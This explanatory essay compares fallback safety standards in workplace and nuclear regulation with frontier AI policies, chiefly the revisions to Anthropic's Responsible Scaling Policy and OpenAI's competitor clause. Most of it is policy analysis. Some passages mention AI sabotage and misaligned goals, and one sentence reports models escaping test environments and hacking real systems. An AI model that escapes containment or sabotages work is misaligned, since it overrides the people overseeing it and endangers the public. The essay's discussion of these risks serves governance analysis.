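# Fallback standards in safety regulation and frontier AI: what happens when the preferred standard cannot be met

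## What a fallback standard is and why one is needed

A fallback standard is a weaker or different safety requirement that a regulator accepts when an operator cannot meet the preferred standard, which is the one the regulator asked for first. The preferred standard may be a level of safety, such as a maximum number of deaths per year, or a kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program will never issue a certain command. Operators sometimes set both standards themselves, as AI companies have often done for their most capable systems. Fallback standards are much older than AI, and engineers have relied on them for aircraft, nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle.

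Suppose a hotel must have working sprinklers on every floor, but the pump breaks on Monday and the spare part won't arrive until Friday. The fire authority could close the hotel, or let it stay open on condition that a guard walks every corridor each half hour, day and night, until the pump works again. Sprinklers are the preferred standard and the patrolled hotel is the fallback. The authority's written permission to operate without meeting a stated requirement is a waiver. The patrol is a compensating measure, an added precaution meant to make up for the missing one. Friday is the expiry date, when the waiver lapses unless the authority renews it. A guard is a poor substitute for sprinklers but may be good enough for four days.

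### Four reasons and five responses

Sometimes a standard is out of reach because nobody knows how to meet it. No known training method guarantees, for instance, that a language model will refuse every dangerous request however the user phrases it. Lawmakers have long allowed for ignorance of this sort. In the United States, limits on toxic substances at work must protect every employee over a whole working life, but only "to the extent feasible", according to the statute in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*. (OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator.)

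In other cases the system may be safe enough, but nobody can measure whether it is. For example, fifty years without a collapse is weak evidence that a dam meets a standard of less than one failure in ten thousand years.

Cost is a third reason, though regulators disagree about how far to accept it. OSHA does not grant a permanent variance, its term for a lasting waiver, on the ground that an employer can't afford to comply. British law allows cost to be considered, within limits described below.

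Finally, a party may be unable to meet the standard alone. A company that withholds a dangerous product achieves little if a competitor sells the same thing, and the AI developer Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it dropped its commitment to pause. These reasons are easy to confuse, and a company may benefit from the confusion by claiming that nobody can meet a standard when it would rather not pay to do so. The reasons also require different evidence. A company can support a claim about cost with its accounts, but a claim about competitors requires facts about what they are doing.

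A regulator faced with any of them has five possible responses:

- accept a lower level of safety;
- accept a different kind of evidence, such as records of careful design where test results are impossible;
- add a compensating measure;
- allow more time;
- stop the activity.

Regulators often combine fixed limits with standards that have a fallback. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets "basic safety levels" for nuclear sites. Two of these are legal limits on radiation dose and have no fallback. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) explains the fallback for the rest. A plant that falls short of one of these levels may keep running only if its operator shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. ONR will also consider shutting the plant down.

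A different method that protects people equally well is not really a fallback, because it gives up no safety. OSHA grants permanent variances for such methods if the employer proves they are equally protective.

### ALARP and the safety case

British law requires employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The classic definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which excuses an employer from taking a precaution only if the money, time and trouble involved are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guide for its own staff, stresses that the test favours taking the precaution, and the employer has to justify not doing so.

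HSE has no formula for deciding when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. Where the risk is to workers, an employer can refuse a measure only if it costs more than about three times its benefits. For the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Suppose a barrier costs £2.5 million and would prevent harm valued at £1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under the rules of thumb, an employer must install it to protect workers but may omit it where the public faces a low risk. Where the public faces a high risk, the employer would have to install it even at £9 million.

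ALARP therefore builds the fallback into the ordinary law. An employer who omits a grossly disproportionate precaution has complied, so it needs no waiver. The omission has no expiry date, although HSE expects employers to review new methods of control from time to time. Older plant can therefore lawfully stay below modern standards for years, perhaps with partial upgrades. HSE is stricter at the design stage, where its document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* rules out accepting a less protected option merely because it is significantly cheaper.

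Critics in the nuclear industry complain of the opposite problem. The UK government's review found that ALARP sometimes forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. It also found the case law inconsistent (one Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording") and recommended replacing the test with plain proportionality. In March 2026, ministers promised in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. They intended to settle the change by the end of 2026 without reducing protection. In September, World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole reform programme. Proportionality would loosen the standard if it came to mean a factor near 1, because the £2.5 million barrier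 would no longer be compulsory for workers.

Operators of hazardous plants usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A gap in the evidence or reasoning is called an assurance deficit. Because a safety case is an argument and not a checklist, operators can use substitute evidence when the ideal kind is missing. This flexibility is useful, but a weak substitute can go unnoticed in a very long document. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. It wants short, practical statements that the operators themselves understand.

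### The same ideas in AI

AI developers have borrowed parts of this approach. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert survey of the field, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, and many of the measures in these frameworks were voluntary.

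Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer tests a new model, and if the model's abilities cross a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before going further. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a system with "High" capability to have, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A system with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development as well. After adding safeguards, developers commonly analyse the remaining risk or write a safety case.

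The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers either saw early warnings or could not rule out that further testing would show that a threshold had been crossed. A developer in that position has to decide what to do without the evidence its own policy relies on.

### The theory of the second best

When one requirement cannot be met, keeping all the others is not always the fallback that loses the least. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this for an economy in which efficiency depends on several conditions holding at once. Under their theory of the second best, when one condition becomes unattainable, it may be better to depart from some of the others too.

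Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives the example of a small country that makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. With no duties at all, consumption would be efficient. But the duty on Z is fixed, so people buy too little Z and too much X. What should the duty on Y be? Zero seems obvious, and it is usually wrong:

- If people consume Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y, because cheaper Y revives the demand for Z.
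- If people consume Y together with X, the duty on Y should be higher than the duty on Z, to discourage the overconsumption of X.
- If Y is a substitute for both, the best duty lies somewhere between zero and the duty on Z.

Safety rules can interact in the same way. A hypothetical chemical plant must have an accurate leak detector and must evacuate at every alarm. It has one leak a year, which would injure ten people if they stayed. Each evacuation injures 0.1 people on average, mostly through falls. With an accurate detector, the evacuation rule is clearly right. But if the only detector on the market gives 200 alarms a year, 199 of them false, following the rule injures 20 people a year, twice as many as ignoring the alarms. If a technician checks each alarm first, and the delay leads to two injuries when the leak is real, the yearly total falls to about two. The best fallback therefore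 breaks the evacuation rule, even though the plant could still follow it.

The theorem does not apply where the parts of a system do not affect each other. Lipsey agrees, though he knows of few if any demonstrated cases in real economies. Safety rules may be easier to separate. For example, a broken sprinkler pump is no reason to relax the rules on wiring. Applying the theorem outside economics takes some argument, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* supplies one by separating the mathematics from its economic interpretation. Lipsey advises policymakers to look for improvements case by case, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement, because nobody knows enough to calculate the second-best optimum for an economy. A regulator following this advice would check which of the remaining rules relied on the missing one.

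### The incentive to fall back

A fallback also gives operators a reason to want the preferred standard to be unachievable. Suppose the preferred standard costs an operator 100 and the fallback costs 20. If the operator can declare the preferred standard unachievable without outside verification, it saves 80 by doing so, whether or not the declaration is true. It also has little reason to look for a cheaper way to meet the preferred standard, because cutting that cost from 100 to 60 would save nothing for an operator already paying 20.

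An outside decision-maker reduces the gain from a false claim. If one false claim in four gets through, an operator who makes one pays 20 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, which averages 80. That is still 20 less than honest compliance costs, so review alone is not enough if asking is free. A fine of 30 for each rejected false claim raises the average to 102.5, which is more than compliance costs. Reviewers do sometimes refuse requests. In 2015 a New York firm, Rosenwach Tank, said it was infeasible to comply with a fall-protection rule and proposed training instead. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* lists the request as denied because the substitute was "not as protective as standard".

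With an expiry date, the operator pays 20 now and 100 later, for a total of 120 (ignoring interest), so an operator who could comply today would do better to do so. This deterrent works only if the operator expects the date to be enforced. If the chance of enforcement is *q*, the expected cost of the false claim is 20 + 100*q*, which exceeds 100 only when *q* is above 0.8. A regulator that renews one waiver in three enforces the date only two-thirds of the time, which is too seldom to deter the claim. Repeated renewal without an accident also makes the departure from the standard look harmless, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance.

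A compulsory stop is harsher. If the activity brings in 150 before safety costs and complying costs 100, the operator keeps 50 by complying and nothing by declaring the standard unachievable, so a false declaration loses it 50. The operator is instead tempted to claim falsely that it meets the standard. A stop also punishes operators who honestly cannot comply, along with everyone who depended on the service, which makes the threat hard to believe when the service is something like a city's electricity.

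### Five questions for every case

The rules for any fallback can be strict or loose at five points, and each case that follows faces the same questions:

1. What triggers the fallback?
2. Who decides?
3. What compensates for the missing requirement?
4. How long does the fallback last?
5. What happens when it runs out?

Under the US statute that OSHA enforces, an employer can apply for a temporary variance if it cannot meet a new standard by its effective date because staff, materials or equipment are unavailable, or because building work cannot finish in time. The employer must commit at the outset to a plan, with dates, for meeting the standard. The Secretary of Labor decides whether to grant the variance by order, after notice to the employees and an opportunity for a hearing. While the order is in force, the employer must take all available steps to protect its workers and follow the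 practices that the order prescribes. The order lasts only as long as the employer needs, up to one year. The Secretary may renew it no more than twice, and the employer must apply for each renewal at least 90 days before the order expires. When the order runs out, the standard applies in full.

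## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concluded that it might be unable to meet the higher levels of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety policy it has issued in nine versions since September 2023. An American employer who cannot meet a workplace standard in time has to ask the Secretary of Labor for an extension, but Anthropic had written the RSP voluntarily and could change it without anyone's permission. The early versions required the company to stop work on a model if it could not make the model safe enough, while the current ones allow it to continue if it keeps certain safeguards and publishes an account of the risks.

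### The if-then design and its exceptions

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards. Some safeguards were against misuse, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Others were against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the developer's protections.

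Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards models that capable would need.

Under this design, if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. The company described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this as having implied a pause in both development and deployment.

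There was an exception from the start, though a narrow one. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only where AI would itself help to prevent it. In version 2.0, of October 2024, a footnote made the exception much wider. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. An imminent catastrophe was no longer necessary. (OpenAI's policy has a competitor clause too.)

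Version 2.0 also relaxed some requirements that Anthropic had missed in the policy's first year, according to the company's public version log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version allowed six months because, the company argued, rushing makes tests worse. The old policy had also called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold. Anthropic had no technique for predicting that far ahead with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates and amended the policy to note the problem. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024, but it was judging its own compliance with rules that it also rewrote.

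### ASL-3 and the insider amendment

Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), this was a precaution. Anthropic had not established that its models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good enough case that they couldn't. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic and wrote this defence of it in a personal capacity.

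That same month, on 14 May, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled people with inside access whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. After the change, Anthropic could meet ASL-3 without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights on his own initiative.

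Anthropic called this a minor revision, but many of the defences that stop outsiders don't work against an employee who already has access. It is unclear from the dates whether Anthropic also met the older standard. But it narrowed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet it, and anyone who heard that ASL-3 was active would have had to read a footnote to learn of the change.

### Version 3.0

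Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the old design. Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

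Anthropic therefore drew up one list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. Some of the recommendations refer to the security levels for protecting model weights defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The highest level is SL5. SL4 would protect the weights against theft by state-level attackers.

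| When a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert-backed teams to make new kinds, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
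| carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
| automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue security research, complete records of AI development, and better tests | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by top states, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

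The right-hand column is the preferred standard and the middle column is the fallback. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic also expects to meet the preferred standard, but does not guarantee this. The gap is widest in the last row, where the recommendation is to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, while Anthropic's own plan consists of projects and goals that may or may not achieve this.

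Williams and Freund point out that the new design also reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer waits for the others, safeguards stay weak under the new default until somebody moves first, whereas under the old one they would have stayed strong until somebody invoked the exception. Anthropic did add a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

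Anthropic dropped one threshold just as it was becoming hard to tell whether its models had reached it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for new models of this strength. This was a sensible way to compensate for a test that no longer gave a clear result. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher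 one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document to compensate for the missing promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals in the first Roadmap included research projects on unconventional ways to protect model weights, and an internal team better at defeating Anthropic's safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report flaws. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but says it will grade its own progress in public and try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

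A Risk Report is closer to a safety case. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish one covering all its publicly available models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. An internal model that carries out large-scale research without human involvement always counts as posing such risk. The report must explain what the models can do, how someone could misuse them, how they might cause harm themselves, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also say why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

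Anthropic also assesses the marginal risk of its models, which is the risk they add to what already exists. In a Risk Report, it could therefore conclude that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable but that it will proceed anyway because its own models add little. If a decision rests even partly on this reasoning, the report needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees whose role is to hold Anthropic to its stated mission.

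Version 3.0 required external review only when both the model was capable enough to reach the research threshold in the last row of the table and the published report had significant redactions. The reviewer would see a full or nearly full copy of the report and assess, among other things, whether the redactions changed the conclusions. None of Anthropic's models required such a review in February 2026, although the company was running trials. An outside party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, which is easier than checking whether its models are safe.

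### Why Anthropic changed the policy

One of the three main reasons Anthropic gives is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models know enough biology to pass most tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic responded by adding the safeguards whenever it was unsure. It had also hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results persuade few people.

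The company also complains that governments have acted slowly. It had expected that by the time models became dangerous, governments would help with the safeguards that no single company could provide. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that it might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites RAND's statement that SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

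This is good evidence about SL5, but Anthropic moved more than SL5 out of its commitments. The industry recommendations in version 3.0 mention SL4, not SL5. Williams and Freund identify SL4 with the old ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic would once have had to meet whatever its competitors did. For SL4 the obstacle seems to be time and expense. Anthropic's leaders thought the relevant capabilities might well arrive within about two years. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers by then unless it paused development, potentially for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He does not think such a slowdown would be a good idea for Anthropic, a judgment based on its drawbacks and on competitors rather than on what is technically possible.

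Karnofsky also argues that the old rules distorted risk assessment. Suppose Anthropic's evaluators think a new model is equally likely to have crossed a threshold or not. The company may have to stop work for years if they say it has, but can continue if they say it hasn't. Since the evidence supports either answer, the consequences are likely to determine which one they give. Employees then have a reason to argue that the model is weaker than it is, or that an inadequate safeguard meets the standard. Under version 3.0, admitting that a model has crossed a threshold or that a safeguard is inadequate has much milder consequences, so Anthropic should find it easier to make such admissions.

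The argument is sound but incomplete, because weakening the consequence is only one way to remove the pressure. Anthropic could also have given the decision to somebody who had nothing to lose by saying yes, which is roughly what aviation and nuclear regulators do.

Karnofsky concludes that a company's commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, because employees who believe that a target is impossible look for ways around it. The best evidence for this view is his experience of ASL-3. He believes that the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving dangerous answers) than they would otherwise have been. This took good classifiers and also cooperation across the company, which a written requirement secured. Teams had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and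 make sure that partners who sold the models ran the same checks.

### The critics and the replies

Many critics consider version 3.0 a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous, and asks whether the company had benefited from people who relied on that commitment. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, who wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

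Anthropic's defenders reply that the company always had the right to revise the RSP and that the competitor footnote made the commitment conditional from the start. They are right about the text. But Karnofsky himself accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct it. A promise that its maker can cancel at any time still has some value, because cancelling it is embarrassing. People who chose a career or a political strategy because of the promise may reasonably feel that they should have heard about the conditions earlier.

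Another complaint is that Anthropic now assesses its own work. It sets the Roadmap goals, judges whether it has met them, writes the Risk Reports and chooses the redactions. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations are able to review every report. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to hire them. They also propose promises that Anthropic could easily keep on its own, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap goals or requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

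Critics also fear that other companies will follow. Many developers modelled their policies on the RSP and could copy its weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. Anthropic has tried to discourage this by presenting the two as a package, but it cannot hold other companies to that. And if one company's restraint is useless unless the others join it, then by Anthropic's own logic it should campaign hard for regulation. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that its efforts fell short.

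On balance they nevertheless support the change. They began with a rather negative view and came round after comparing the three options that they think Anthropic had:

- **Keep the promise and pause.** Anthropic would fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Keep the promise and use the escape clause.** Anthropic could go on releasing models, but it would have a motive to argue that they added little risk even when they added a lot.
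- **Drop the promise openly.** Anthropic would explain why and add other measures, such as the Risk Reports.

They prefer the open change because they would rather have an honest policy than one nobody will follow. They were less worried than other critics about losing the pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

The comparison is useful but incomplete. The temptation to understate marginal risk remains under version 3.0, since Anthropic may still go ahead on the ground that it adds little risk. But the board and the trust must now approve the reasoning, and the public can read most of it. Anthropic says it also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found this option the hardest to notice, because every promise would have appeared intact.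 The insider amendment of May 2025 was a small step of this kind.

### Later versions and the first Roadmap goals

The versions that followed made much smaller changes. According to Anthropic's log, version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, stated explicitly that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, even if the RSP does not require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic now needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer and must brief the trust regularly. This partly addresses the complaint about self-grading, since a review no longer depends only on narrow conditions that Anthropic wrote. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between the regular reports.

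The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July. A model now meets the policy's threshold for new weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is more specific than the February wording, which referred to significant help to a threat actor.

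The research threshold has become more specific too. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling the work each researcher does would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

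In April, only five weeks after the Roadmap appeared, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of its goals. It had launched the research projects on protecting model weights and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. But a company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything more secure. Anthropic has replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for running the projects, which will be a better test, especially if it misses one and has to report it.

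### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers across the industry had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed some of its own work.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported both. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to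 address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the six-week delay applied to public release and to use by employees.

The confusion arose because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three separate delays:

- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The purpose was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces this passage in full.
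- **General release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. CyberScoop quotes this passage, which sets no number of weeks.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic delayed the full deployment of one frontier model inside the company and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

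So the six weeks apply to training. Amodei says that no incident prompted this delay and that Anthropic may extend it if unsatisfied with its progress by January. According to Nolan, he also says that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

### A pause by choice and a pause by promise

Amodei presents these delays as voluntary, so they are evidence on whether a company will hold itself back when it has not promised to, a question that had divided people since February. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Nine months later Anthropic postponed its next model without a policy that compelled it to, which shows that competition does not rule out every voluntary delay.

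The delay was short, however. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the race is that close, a company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week delay but not after a two-year one, and Karnofsky thought the old rules might have required a pause of years. The November delay does not show whether Anthropic would accept a pause that made it lose its position. Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, though investors may have had other reasons to buy.

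The six-week postponement may also matter less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The model has many uncertain assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that the other research reduces the delay. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security, which was one of the main purposes of the postponement.

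A promised pause is useful even before anyone has to pause, because it gives staff a reason to prepare. Anthropic's staff knew years ahead that they would need ASL-3, and they had it ready. In November the company held back releases because it had found its classifiers were not good enough for the models it had already built. With a published requirement, the teams responsible might have started earlier.

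A promise also gives outsiders something to check. Under the original RSP they could at least compare a model's test results with a written threshold, however ambiguous. In November Anthropic said only that it required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Outsiders cannot tell whether it will have met that standard in January, and it needs nobody's approval to resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, what it calls "employee-like access". They would be well placed to settle such doubts if they are free to publish their findings.

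Discretion had the advantage that Anthropic could act without first proving that a model had crossed a line, and its evaluators had no such finding to avoid. Anthropic could also respond to dangers that its policy did not list. Version 3.0 had dropped all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment without making them a formal category. According to CyberScoop, models from Anthropic and several other companies escaped from test environments the following summer, and some hacked into real systems. A company that acted only on written thresholds would have had none that covered these incidents.

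### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei would prefer not to leave such decisions to companies. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for this and considers a general halt both infeasible and undesirable. Instead he proposes a law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
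2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
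5. The government would control the pace of AI development, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by stopping them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match.

For the last of these, Amodei prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. This is the if-then design of 2023, except that a government agency would be the judge instead of the company. It would address Anthropic's main objection to its old policy, since the rule would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both.

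In the meantime, Anthropic is trying the waiting period itself, but for only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost indescribably inadequate. Lifland is less critical, and estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, a bigger effect than that of the training delay. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months.

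Lifland disagrees with Amodei about thresholds, however, and would rather limit computing power. He supports giving the government the power to block a model, which he thinks is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he expects the government's decisions to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. A government agency deciding whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon would face the same ambiguous evidence that Anthropic did.

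## OpenAI and other developers: relaxing safeguards when a competitor has none

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its escape clause with a policy that promised less from the start. OpenAI appears to have kept a similar clause. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, sets safeguard requirements and lets the company lower them if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI faced a different problem in the summer of 2026, when its model Astra reached a capability level for which the framework described almost no safeguards.

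### The clause of April 2025

OpenAI added the competitor clause when it revised the framework in April 2025. The revision tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must meet four conditions:

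1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The first two conditions make the clause hard to use on a rumour or in secret. The trigger is also narrower than in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, under which a competitor only had to be about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's summary does not define a "meaningful" increase, set an expiry date, or specify when the company would restore the old requirements if the competitor improved.

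The fourth condition is weaker than it looks, because harm depends on a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and each successful attempt does one unit of harm, for a total of 10. OpenAI's safeguards stop 92, but its model is more capable, so each successful attempt does two units of harm, for a total of 16. OpenAI's product would do more harm despite its better safeguards. Only the third condition would rule this out, and it depends on the undefined word.

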